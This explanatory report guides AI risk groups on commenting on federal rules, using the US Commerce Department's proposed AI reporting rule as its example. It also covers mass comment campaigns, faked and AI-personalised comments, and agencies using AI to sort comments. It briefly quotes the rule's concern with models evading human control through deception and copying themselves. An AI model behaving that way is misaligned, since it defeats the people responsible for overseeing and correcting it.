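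BIS appears never to have issued a final rule on the proposal, which means it never had to answer the comments. The department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of a later agenda, includes it among neither the pending rules nor the withdrawn ones. But the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission doesn't settle whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal.

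### From "pause AI" to a request BIS could answer

A volunteer group could have used this docket to call for a pause in AI development. Six steps would have turned that demand into a comment that BIS had to answer, whether or not the group used a language model to help draft it.

A comment should address a question the agency has asked. BIS invited comments on the whole proposal but said it was particularly interested in how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the information, and where to set the thresholds. It did not ask whether companies should be training these models at all. The group should therefore work out what a government would need before it could pause anything. It would need to know who was about to train a very large model, and whether it finds out depends on the threshold.

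A comment should name the provision it addresses. The training threshold is in proposed § 702.7(a)(1)(i), but the group should also read the definitions. BIS defined a "training run" as any process by which a model learns from data, including both initial training and later fine-tuning, but did not say whether a developer must add the stages together. A developer could use 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and another 7 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It could then argue that neither run exceeded the threshold, although the total was 1.4 × 10^26.

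The comment can state the change it wants in one sentence, such as "BIS should make clear that developers must add up all their training of the same model." It makes sense to present this as a clarification, since Shapiro found that agencies agreed to clarifications more often than to substantive changes. The label is accurate here because the text is ambiguous, but staff would notice if a group used it for a request to cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

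The arithmetic shows that the gap exists, but the group also needs evidence that developers train this way. OpenAI provided some the day after the proposal appeared, when it announced its o1 model and reported that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning. The group should then connect the gap to the agency's reasons for the rule. BIS said it needed test results on dangerous capabilities, including whether a model could copy and spread itself. If a developer stayed below the threshold by counting each stage separately, BIS would have no occasion to ask for those results.

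**A comment is more useful if it offers replacement text.** An agency is more likely to adopt an idea it can use than to act on general criticism, according to MIT Communication Lab's *Public comment on pending regulation*. Drafting the text also tends to reveal problems with the idea that weren't visible in the argument for it.

The group has to anticipate objections itself, because agencies control when they post comments and the group may not see opposing ones before the deadline. For example, a first draft might count all the training a model has ever had. The industry would object that a startup that slightly adjusted a huge downloaded model would then have to report to BIS. Counting only the developer's own operations solves this.

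Brookings' *How to effectively comment on regulations* (2018) recommends putting the docket number, subject heading, Federal Register date and page number at the top of the comment, followed by an introduction that explains who the writer is and why they are interested. The table compares a weak comment with a strong one, both invented.

| Step | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "I am writing about the dangers of AI." | "This comment responds to your third request, on collection thresholds." |
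| Provision | None | "It concerns the training threshold in proposed § 702.7(a)(1)(i)." |
| Change | "Pause AI now, before it is too late." | "BIS should clarify that developers must add up all their training of the same model." |
| Evidence | "Experts agree that AI could kill us all." | "A developer could train a model in two stages of 7 × 10^25 operations and report neither, although the total is 1.4 × 10^26. BIS would then not learn whether the model had passed tests for self-replication." |
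| Replacement text | None | "Before the semicolon, insert: 'or any training run that brings the covered U.S. person's own total for the same model above 10^26 operations'." |
| Objection | "Only the AI companies could oppose this." | "A small company that adapts another developer's model would count only its own operations, so it would rarely have to report." |

BIS could have dismissed the weak version in one sentence by saying that it had no power to order a pause. If it had issued a final rule, it would probably have had to give the strong version a reasoned answer, because accepting the point would have meant changing the rule's text.

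The strong version would also have fallen far short of a pause, since it would have closed only one loophole in a reporting rule for at most a few dozen companies. A group that thinks only a halt would help could reasonably decide that this isn't worth its time. The best argument for doing it anyway is that any future halt would need someone in government who knows which training runs are under way, and Bullock expected the reports to build that kind of expertise inside BIS.

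### Whether to match the government's priorities or state the risk plainly

AI risk activists disagree about how far to adapt their message. The dispute was especially active in early 2025, when the White House asked for views on its AI Action Plan. The administration had said it wanted to sustain American dominance in AI and remove burdens on developers. Some people in the AI safety community advised submitters to present safety measures as a way to keep the US ahead. They didn't expect the government to be very receptive, but thought a submission was worth the small effort.

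Matching a comment's arguments to the agency's purposes has legal and practical advantages. An agency has to justify a rule by the purposes in its statute, so it can use a commenter's argument only if the argument serves those purposes. For BIS that meant national defense. A government lawyer could also easily dismiss human extinction as speculation, which an agency doesn't have to answer. And an official who wants to act on a comment has to persuade colleagues and superiors, which is easier with reasons they already accept.

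If everyone who wants a halt asks for better reporting instead, officials reading the docket will conclude that nobody wants a halt. A borrowed argument can also backfire. If a group says that safety testing will help the US win the AI race, it has endorsed the race, and a company can reply that the US would win faster without the tests. A group that campaigns for a halt in public but talks only about competitiveness in its comments may also look evasive to officials who check its website. Groups whose main demands are prohibitions, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI, have the most to lose by toning those demands down.

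Little direct evidence shows which approach works better. The studies of rulemaking don't compare different ways of framing the same request. Former EPA regulators' preference for data suggests that framing may matter less than either side thinks. The BIS docket might have provided a test, but the rule was abandoned for reasons unrelated to the comments.

The BIS proposal weakens one assumption behind the dispute, that officials won't take loss of control seriously. Its definition of the models BIS cared about included those capable of "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", so a commenter could have written frankly about AI systems escaping control and stayed on topic. Only the demand for a halt was outside the agency's power. A group can therefore state its reasons plainly and still make a modest request.

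In a rulemaking, the introduction is a good place for the group to say, in two sentences, that it believes advanced AI could cause human extinction and that it supports an international halt. The group can use the rest of the comment for requests the agency can grant. When staff split the comment up, the introduction won't weaken the numbered points that follow.

A group responding to an RFI can lead with its demand for a halt without giving up any legal advantage, because the agency has no duty to answer. An RFI can also inform recommendations to Congress or other governments, which have powers that an agency lacks. The group should still answer the questions in the request and propose at least one step that the office could take itself.

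In either case, a group should give only reasons it believes. A group that cares more about extinction can still honestly argue that reporting would help national defense, provided it thinks so. It shouldn't use a defense argument it thinks is wrong, even if the argument might be persuasive.

### Common mistakes

Even careful readers can end up commenting on a question the agency didn't ask. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological data, which worry people who fear engineered pandemics. But BIS said in the proposal that it would deal with those models in a separate survey, so it could have set aside even a good comment on the biological threshold as off-topic. If a notice is unclear about what it covers, the simplest remedy is to ask the agency. BIS gave the name, phone number and email address of an official, and NRC encourages commenters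 to contact it with questions.

Format rules vary between requests for comment. The request for views on the AI Action Plan limited each person or organization to one submission of up to 15 pages, in type no smaller than 12 points, with a set statement agreeing to publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked commenters to cite the rule's identification number and to start the file name of any confidential version with "BC" and of the public version with "P". It said it would assume that a file with neither was public. If a group had submitted a company's unpublished test results without "BC" in the file name, BIS could have published them on Regulations.gov.

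An agency can't grant a request for something it has no power to do. *Tips on Writing Effective Public Comments*, by the law firm Simas & Associates, explains that agencies must stay within their existing authority and can't use rulemaking as a substitute for legislation. BIS, for example, could ask companies questions about their models, but the section of the Defense Production Act it cited gave it no power to stop them from training. The notice's "authority" paragraph usually identifies the relevant statute, which commenters can read before they start writing.

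Experienced organizations can run into these limits too. IAPS suggested that BIS might share safety-critical information from the reports with other bodies. But the Defense Production Act forbids disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Sharing it outside the government would probably have needed that determination, so the request would have been stronger if it had proposed a way to get one.

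A supportive comment can hurt a rule by praising it for the wrong reasons. Opponents of the BIS rule argued that it had little to do with national defense. A supporter who welcomed it as a first step toward licensing all advanced AI would have given them a useful quotation. The damage might have been small, because a court would judge the rule mainly on the agency's reasons, but the comment would not have helped.

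A group that stays silent about the parts of a proposed rule it likes may leave the agency with only the opposing arguments. BIS proposed quarterly reporting, and Anthropic asked it to halve the number of reports. If nobody had defended the quarterly schedule, the agency would have had only the companies' account of the burden. A page on what could happen in six months of AI development, with dates and examples, would have taken little work to write. Protect Democracy's *What Makes an Effective Public Comment* (2025) advises commenters to address trade-offs and opposing views where they can, and this applies equally when they agree with the agency.

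## Organizing many comments: how mass campaigns are counted and discounted

A group with thousands of supporters can organize a mass comment campaign, in which supporters send in many identical or near-identical comments. Usually the group writes a form letter, posts it online and asks people to add their names and send it. In 2014 the EPA proposed its Waters of the United States rule, on which waters the Clean Water Act protects. The agency received more than a million comments, and about 90 percent were identical letters from campaigns, according to Brookings' *More than spam?*, a study by Rachel Augustine Potter.

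### How agencies group identical comments

The EPA handles campaigns more systematically than most agencies, which is one reason researchers study it so much. It uses software similar to a plagiarism checker to find comments with substantially the same text. For each batch, it creates one docket entry with a sample letter, the number of copies and the sponsor's name, if staff can identify it. The political scientist Steven Balla told a House subcommittee in his testimony, *Fake It Till They Make It* (Balla, 2020), that the EPA often mentions a campaign once in its response document and gives one brief reply to everyone who took part. A stand-alone comment usually gets several mentions, because the agency replies separately to each argument or piece of evidence.

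The EPA still works this way on its largest rules. In February 2026 it rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The National Law Review reports that the proposal drew about 572,000 comments and that the docket includes entries summarizing several hundred mail campaigns.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, approved of this kind of grouping in its nonbinding *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). It wanted the General Services Administration to give every agency a common tool for finding duplicates. The Conference said agencies could post a single example of identical comments, or only the passages that differ, if they explain how people can check that their own comments arrived. Any total an agency reports should still include every copy. The Conference also suggested that agencies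 invite organizers to send one comment with many signatures.

Some advocacy groups warned in Free Press' *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* that a draft of the recommendation might denigrate mass comments as disruptive, and they objected to treating real people's letters like fraudulent ones. In the final version, the Conference gave separate advice on faked comments and said it didn't mean to imply that widespread participation was a problem.

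Many campaigns ask supporters to add a few sentences of their own. Software that picks out the differing text can help staff find those sentences, but they will matter only if they contain something the agency can use. Rewording the letter to get past the software gains little, because staff sort comments by the points they make. (Software can now write a different letter for each supporter, as in a campaign aimed at Southern California's air board, which makes copies harder to detect.)

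### Why the law lets an agency answer once

An agency must respond to significant points, however many people make them, so one good reply can answer 20,000 letters that make the same argument. If the letters only state a preference, the agency may have little to answer, because it has to decide on the record and not by a count of comments. However, Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* quotes a reply to several campaigns in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acknowledged that a rough count of letters for and against might show how much interest the public had in a topic.

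The Clean Air Act gives commenters another reason to be specific. The EPA notes in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that a court reviewing a rule under that law can generally consider only objections that someone raised "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period. A form letter asking the agency to protect the climate probably wouldn't meet that test, while a detailed brief from the same organization could.

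In the same proceeding, the EPA cited climate modeling from the comment period, which it said its own analysis confirmed, to argue that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would barely affect global temperature or sea level. The agency had already proposed the repeal, so the modeling probably strengthened its case more than it changed anyone's mind. The EPA dropped a separate argument about climate science that it had proposed, but it still repealed the vehicle standards that some commenters had written in to save. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the EPA's remaining case still depends on a scientific conclusion, that vehicle emissions are too small to matter.

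### Who organizes the campaigns

Potter counted mass comment campaigns on 359 rules that the EPA proposed from 2007 to 2014. Only 57 of the rules, or 16 percent, drew any. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and theirs averaged 14,083 comments, compared with 6,556 for industry's. However, industry lobbies the EPA directly far more than advocacy groups do.

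Potter found that 57 percent of the campaigns urged the EPA to adopt the rule as proposed, 30 percent wanted stricter standards, and the rest wanted a weaker rule or none. About 45 percent of industry campaigns referred to a particular part of the proposal, compared with 25 percent of advocacy groups' campaigns, which relied more on general statements such as "I value clean air."

Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* matched comments that shared text to identify the groups that organized mass comments to federal agencies from 2005 to 2020. It found that 100 advocacy organizations mobilized more than 80 percent of all public comments, and that most of these organizations lobbied in the same public interest coalitions. Astroturfing, in which a sponsor passes off a paid or centrally produced campaign as spontaneous public opinion, was rare and almost always a response to a large public interest campaign.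 The data came from Regulations.gov, so they probably leave out the 2017 net neutrality comments to the Federal Communications Commission, which has its own filing system. Most of those 22 million comments were fake.

Because of this concentration, most people learn of a proposed rule only if one of these organizations picks it for a campaign. A new AI risk group would have to build a large mailing list or persuade an organization that has one to take an interest in AI.

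### What happened to 1,049 campaigns at the EPA

*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of how an agency treats mass comment campaigns. It compared 1,049 campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017 with comments that people and organizations had sent outside any campaign. The EPA referred to campaigns in its responses, but at a lower rate than to other comments. Its final rules generally didn't match the changes that commenters had requested, especially those requested by campaigns. The study concluded that legal requirements influence the agency's responses more than political considerations do, since form letters usually contain little that the law requires it to consider.

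One of the researchers, Aryamala Prasad, gave more detailed figures from an earlier version covering 21 rules. In GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), she compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organizations:

| Measure | Mass campaigns | Organizations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
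| Average references per comment or campaign | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The last row combines five features of each rule: who it covered, which substances it covered, what outcomes it required, when it took effect, and what monitoring and reporting it required. The average form letter had 223 words, so it could hardly have discussed all five. Longer letters tended to get more references. The median campaign had 408 submissions, far fewer than the famous ones, but a few very large campaigns raised the average to 10,487.

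The gap in references is weak evidence of influence, because agencies often cite comments they reject. The gap in consistency is more interesting, but it may have little to do with the comments' format. Campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines. An agency might find it easier to delay a deadline than to tighten a standard, regardless of who asks or how.

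### Judge-Lord's objection

Judge-Lord thinks Balla and his colleagues made the wrong comparison. A large environmental group might have its lawyers write a long technical comment and its digital staff write a short form letter on the same rule. The letter is meant to show the EPA that many people support what the lawyers are asking for, not to inform it better than the technical comment does. A more useful test is whether the lawyers get more of what they ask for when form letters support them.

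Judge-Lord also objects to counting each organization's letter as a separate campaign, which produced nearly 50 campaigns per rule. He argues that EPA rules rarely have more than two or three coalitions running campaigns. If 40 environmental groups make the same demand and lose, that is closer to one defeat than to 40.

*Policy Influence* therefore compares coalitions. From 58 million comments on about 45,000 proceedings at 161 agencies, it takes a random sample of 31 rules with mass campaigns, then adds 45 rules on which the same organizations had commented without one. Research assistants read what each organization had asked for, compared the draft with the final rule, and scored the result from −2, for a change in the opposite direction, to 2, for getting most of what it wanted. The sample contained 256 coalitions, counting organizations that lobbied alone, and 46 of them had mobilized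 at least 100 form letters.

The Waters of the United States rule shows how the scoring worked. The Natural Resources Defense Council filed a 69-page technical comment for several environmental groups, and their coalition of 15 organizations mobilized about 944,000 form letters. The final rule kept the protections they wanted for tributaries and added some for other waters, but it left exemptions for ditches in place, and the coalition scored 1. A coalition of three environmental groups also scored 1 on an earlier rule about fine-particle pollution, without any form letters.

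Two cases are weak evidence, but the full sample didn't show a clear benefit from campaigns either. After accounting for the agency, the president, the coalition's size and its position on the rule, Judge-Lord found that business-led and other private interest coalitions did slightly better with a campaign, though the difference could easily be chance. Public interest coalitions scored about one point lower when they ran a campaign. The letters are unlikely to have caused this. Judge-Lord suggests that public interest groups often campaign when they expect to lose, because campaigning brings in members and donors for the next fight. Much of the gap came from campaigns against the first Trump administration's rules.

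Supporting the proposed rule was a far better predictor of success, worth about 1.5 points, partly because agencies often finalize a rule much as they proposed it.

The study could have missed some real effects. It has few campaigns, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. Agencies may write a milder draft because they expect a campaign, which the scores can't reflect. The sample also leaves out withdrawn proposals, so it would miss a campaign that stopped a rule completely. This may be the most important gap for AI risk activists trying to stop a bad rule.

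#### Whether campaigns work through Congress

A campaign might also work indirectly by getting legislators involved. Judge-Lord found that rules with more mass comments drew more comments from members of Congress, though the correlation was modest (0.24) and controversial rules would attract both anyway. In his model, a campaign was associated with about twice as many supportive legislators for private interest coalitions, but only about 20 percent more for public interest ones.

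His tables give little support for his conclusions that legislators' backing helps coalitions succeed and goes mostly to business-led ones. Each additional supportive legislator was associated with about 0.01 points of success on the five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among similar coalitions without a campaign, public interest ones had about twice as many legislators on their side as private interest ones. The claim about business may still hold for raw totals, since the model adjusts for other differences between coalitions. But the results give a group planning a campaign little reason to expect that letters from Congress will win over the agency.

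The best evidence for the indirect route is an anecdote about the Federal Trade Commission's Do Not Call rule on telemarketing. When the agency proposed the rule, staff expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Consumer groups encouraged thousands of people to write in support. Agency officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" those allies, and Congress passed a law the next year confirming the agency's authority. The rule was popular with nearly everyone, so it isn't a typical case.

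Agency leaders can also use a large count to defend a decision they have already made. Potter describes a 2011 hearing before a Republican-led House committee where an EPA official cited more than 800,000 comments in support of a clean air rule. About two-thirds of the comments came from campaigns.

### The dispute over whether numbers should count

The Administrative Conference deliberately left open how much weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side. Three of its senior fellows filed separate statements about it. Richard Pierce wrote that letters that merely support or oppose a rule have no value to an agency's decision, and that their number doesn't reliably measure public opinion. He blamed mass campaigns on the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote. As long as people believe this, he argued, each side will keep trying to outnumber the other,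 and useful evidence will get harder to find. Randolph May largely agreed, and recalled that the millions of net neutrality comments often made it nearly impossible to search that docket for relevant information.

Nina Mendelson, the third fellow, agrees that rulemaking isn't a vote but thinks public preferences are often relevant. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people submit "data, views, or arguments", and a preference is a view. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, she argues that Congress often asks agencies to make value judgments, such as how to balance recreation and mining on public land. Views matter less for other decisions. Public affection for an animal, for instance, doesn't help an agency decide whether it is endangered.

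Mendelson sees a large number of letters as a reason for an agency to investigate. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard created zones in the Great Lakes for live-fire weapons practice, and later abandoned them. She thinks it would have discovered the public's resistance earlier if it had seriously sought comments. An agency can also take letters seriously without doing what they ask. When people wrote to the Transportation Department asking to switch off their airbags, mostly because of unfounded fears, the department held focus groups and decided that a public information campaign would be safer than letting everyone switch them off. Mendelson wants agencies to give such letters at least a brief answer.

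The legal scholar Michael Herz accepts that preferences can matter, but calls counting comments "a terrible way" to add them up. People who respond to an advocacy group's email aren't a representative sample of the public. Judge-Lord replies that officials may have nothing better, because pollsters rarely ask about the details of a proposed rule. Another scholar, Daniel Rauch, has suggested adding opinion polls to the comment process. An AI risk group could commission its own poll and attach the results and full questionnaire to its comment. The agency might still give the poll little weight, but a well-designed one would be better evidence of public opinion than any number of form letters.

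Herz's larger complaint, in The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs*, is that campaigns waste what people know. In 2021 the Education Department asked how to better run its program for forgiving public service workers' student loans. It had rejected about 98 percent of applicants, so millions of people could have described what went wrong. It received 48,332 comments, but about 28,000 contained all or part of one form letter and about 7,500 more came from a second campaign. The letters contained general complaints about red tape and information the department already had.

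Repetition could have been useful there. Herz points out that if 15,000 people had each reported being misled by the same instruction, the department would have known it had a serious problem. Each report, unlike each copy of an opinion, would have been a separate observation.

According to *Public Pressure*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another legal scholar, found in 2005 that ordinary people's comments raised important concerns that interest groups had missed, and he proposed reforms to help more people comment and to make their comments more sophisticated. His work is often cited in defense of mass participation, but it supports personal comments more than form letters, which by design repeat what the organizer wrote.

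Two EPA lawyers have defended form letters too. Garbow and McDermott (2014), in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, say that staff can group and count identical comments with little effort, so the letters needn't distract from technical ones. In their view, someone who signs a group's letter is endorsing an analysis they don't have time to do themselves. The signatures show how widely people value the analysis, though they don't make it more accurate. They add that a large response can reveal public interest the agency hadn't expected.

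Much of this dispute depends on what the agency has to decide. Whether a developer must add up several stages of training is a technical question, and 100,000 letters wouldn't change the right answer. How much risk of catastrophe the public should accept for faster progress in AI is a value judgment, and Mendelson's argument is strongest there. But an agency can weigh the public's views only if its statute leaves that choice to it.

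### Form letters, personal comments or one brief

Suppose two nonprofits and a volunteer group want to respond to a proposed reporting rule like the one from BIS. They could ask 1,000 supporters to send a form letter, help 50 people write their own comments, or file one joint technical brief. The invented figures below show how the costs might compare.

| | 1,000 form letters | 50 personal comments | One joint brief |
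|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' hours | 12 | 30 | 120 |
| Supporters' hours | 83 | 100 | 0 |
| Distinct issues raised | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Issues specific enough to need an answer | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The form letter takes each supporter five minutes, and a personal comment takes two hours. For the personal comments, the organizers spend their 30 hours finding suitable people, explaining the rule to them and suggesting questions they could answer. A lawyer and an engineer do most of the work on the brief.

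Counting everyone's time, the brief takes about 17 hours for each issue that needs an answer, and the personal comments take about 33. But the personal comments take less of the organizers' time, at under eight hours per issue, so a volunteer group with many engineers and few staff might do well to start with them.

That estimate depends heavily on who the 50 people are. An engineer who has run safety tests or protected model weights can tell BIS something it may not know. If the 50 people mostly describe their fears about AI, the number of issues that need an answer could fall to zero, and the supporters would have spent 100 hours writing what are effectively form letters, only longer. Such letters may fit better in a broad request for information, like the AI Action Plan request that many artists answered.

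The organizers should also avoid giving everyone the same facts to repeat. But if several people have independently seen the same problem, they should all report it. Shapiro found that agencies wrote longer replies to issues that several commenters raised, though the agencies were no more likely to agree.

If the groups can do only one thing, the brief is the safest choice because it can combine the legal argument, the evidence and the replacement text. Dwidar's research suggests adding a different kind of co-signer, such as a cybersecurity company. The groups can also use what they learn from the personal comments, so it makes sense to collect those at least a week before the deadline.

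Form letters take so little work that they are worth adding if the groups can use the count outside the docket. They might use it to recruit members or to show a legislator how many constituents care, which is why many campaigns collect postal codes. The letter should endorse the brief by name and repeat one of its specific requests. The groups could also collect the 1,000 names on a single comment, as the Administrative Conference suggested, so that the agency doesn't have to sort separate letters.

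A campaign can also do harm by drawing opponents' attention to a rule. When the Treasury Department proposed rules on internet gambling, the unusual public interest brought in groups of legislators on both sides. If few people are watching a rule and agency staff already seem open to a technical fix, the groups may do better to file the brief without a mass campaign.

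## Comments written by AI and comments read by AI

A campaign can now use a language model to write a different letter for every supporter, and agencies have begun using the same technology to sort and summarize the comments they receive. One model may therefore write a comment and another read it, with no person paying close attention to either step.

### Fake comments before language models

People were faking public comments before language models could write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission moved to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general later traced over 8.5 million of them to a campaign led by broadband companies. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023), the companies paid marketing firms that submitted many of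 the comments under the names and addresses of real people without their consent. A computer science student used software to submit more than 7 million comments in support of the rules under invented names.

Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov without writing more comments. The site asked anyone who attached a file how many people it represented, then added the answer, up to 999,999, to the public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test in which the total on one docket rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The government has since removed the question, but a group that quotes an older total should check it against the number of published comments.

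### The Southern California air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric. The rules set targets for heat pumps to make up 30 percent of sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, and put a fee on gas appliances without banning them. Staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

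Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. In June 2025 the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules and sent them back to a committee.

The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that has called itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had used its own database to contact more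 than half a million people in the region.

Some of the emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, though that may be how the platform sends mail. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two said they had sent the emails, and three said they knew nothing about them.

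Three denials are a good reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence about the other 20,000 emails. Even if the five people were a random sample of all the senders, the share of unauthorized emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't, because people who find a strange letter in their name have more reason to reply. The district said it couldn't draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

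Nobody has proved that AI wrote the emails either. Clevinger denies using it for this campaign but confirms that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district reviewed the emails' language patterns and metadata but did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them. Legislators and headline writers have often called the emails AI-generated.

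In February 2026, advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, 2026). Twenty-two state and local elected officials later made a similar request (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*). Their letter also covered a campaign in the Bay Area. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that air regulators there had received at least ten emails in the names of people who hadn't agreed to send them. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and prosecutors don't appear to have announced one since. The air district has considered a secure comment portal and a check that each sender is human.

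### Why a board may count emails when an agency doesn't

People inside the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. If they were right, the number of emails mattered more than it usually does in a federal rulemaking, where the agency must base its decision on the rulemaking record.

The air board's members, a mix of elected officials and appointees, can vote against their own specialists. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) notes that they did so here, rejecting rules the staff had recommended. A city council member who receives thousands of angry emails may reasonably worry about the next election, but a staff engineer has no such reason to change a pollution estimate.

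The emails were only part of the opposition. Klink said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The US attorney for the area had threatened a legal challenge, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents there were worried about the cost. The rules lost 7 to 5, so they would have won a majority without the emails only if the emails had changed at least two votes, and there is no public evidence that they changed any.

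If AI risk activists have many supporters but few specialists, their supporters may have more influence at a city council or state board than in a federal docket. Fake comments can also do the most damage at these local and state bodies, so officials there may soon demand better proof that the senders are real.

### California's ban on AI impersonation

In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill on AI-written comments, and cited the air board case in support of it. He argues that officials could once tell how much people cared from the effort they put into writing a comment, and that AI can cut that effort to nothing. The governor signed the bill on September 30.

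The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to make it look as if a real person has contacted a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from the terms "persons" and "members of the public" in state laws on rulemaking, open meetings and public records. People can still use AI to help with their own comments if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

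Legislators added that exception after two civil liberties groups objected to the bill, warning that officials would have no clear way to tell who had used AI and might question members of the public or leave out real comments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for legislators, acknowledged that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so it wasn't clear what that part of the bill would do.

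The impersonation ban covers only fakes made with AI. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban wouldn't have applied to the CiviClick emails even if all of them had been forged, though other fraud laws might have. The law also lets agencies use detection tools that California requires large AI companies to provide. But the committee's analysis describes those as tools for checking audio, images and video, so they may not work on emails.

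### What a model adds to an honest comment

Language models can help people who comment in their own names. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which participants drafted public comments with and without help from a language model. The model made writing significantly easier at every level of education, and the comments written with it got consistently higher quality ratings. It didn't improve people's understanding of the policy, which still depended mainly on their education.

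Higher ratings might help an inexperienced writer get a serious reading, but the experiment didn't test whether an agency would change anything in response. The strong comment on the BIS reporting rule depended on noticing a gap in the definition of a "training run". Current models could probably find that gap, but a commenter who doesn't understand it can't tell whether the model has read the rule correctly, and won't be able to answer if agency staff ask a question.

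Honest use of AI can also produce more comments than officials can handle. In Britain, a couple built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a planning application. The service scans applications for possible grounds for objection and drafts the letters. Its users are real people with real complaints, but experts told the Guardian that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt.

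### How agencies use AI to read comments

The growing number of comments gives agencies a reason to automate their reading. Marcum and Paine (2026) found in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that Regulations.gov published an average of about 46,000 comments a year on rulemakings from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Most of the increase came from a few dockets that drew huge responses.

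*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Transportation Department's plans describe AI agents that sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment.

Sorting comments by sentiment does little to help an agency find the significant points it has to answer. If software labels a comment "supportive" and staff read no further, they could miss a serious flaw the comment identifies. Sorting by subject is more useful, though software can send a passage to the wrong specialist, just as a contractor can. Lee also reports a broader legal worry. Agencies have to show reasoned decision-making, but people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.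 A court would probably care more about whether the agency answered the important comments than about how it sorted them.

Agencies could also use AI to answer comments. An article on the Yale Journal on Regulation website describes a hypothetical housing agency that uses AI to draft a proposed repeal, analyze the comments and write the final notice, with a person reviewing each draft. The public might find this process more responsive than usual because the agency could reply individually to more commenters, but a detailed reply is weak evidence that anyone reconsidered the rule.

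In October 2026, the Administrative Conference asked for comments on how agencies process public input. AI risk groups with technical staff could suggest that agencies test their software on comments that people have also read and publish the error rates.

### What Canada's summaries left out

The most detailed evidence on AI summaries comes from Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy in 2025 and 2026. The government collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people, who answered up to 26 questions. It used several language models to classify the responses, and people reviewed the work at several stages. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) checked the official summaries on education and public trust against what people had written. The paper reports a sample of 5,253 respondents, but this counts 2,392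 people twice because they answered on both topics, so the audit covered about 2,861 people.

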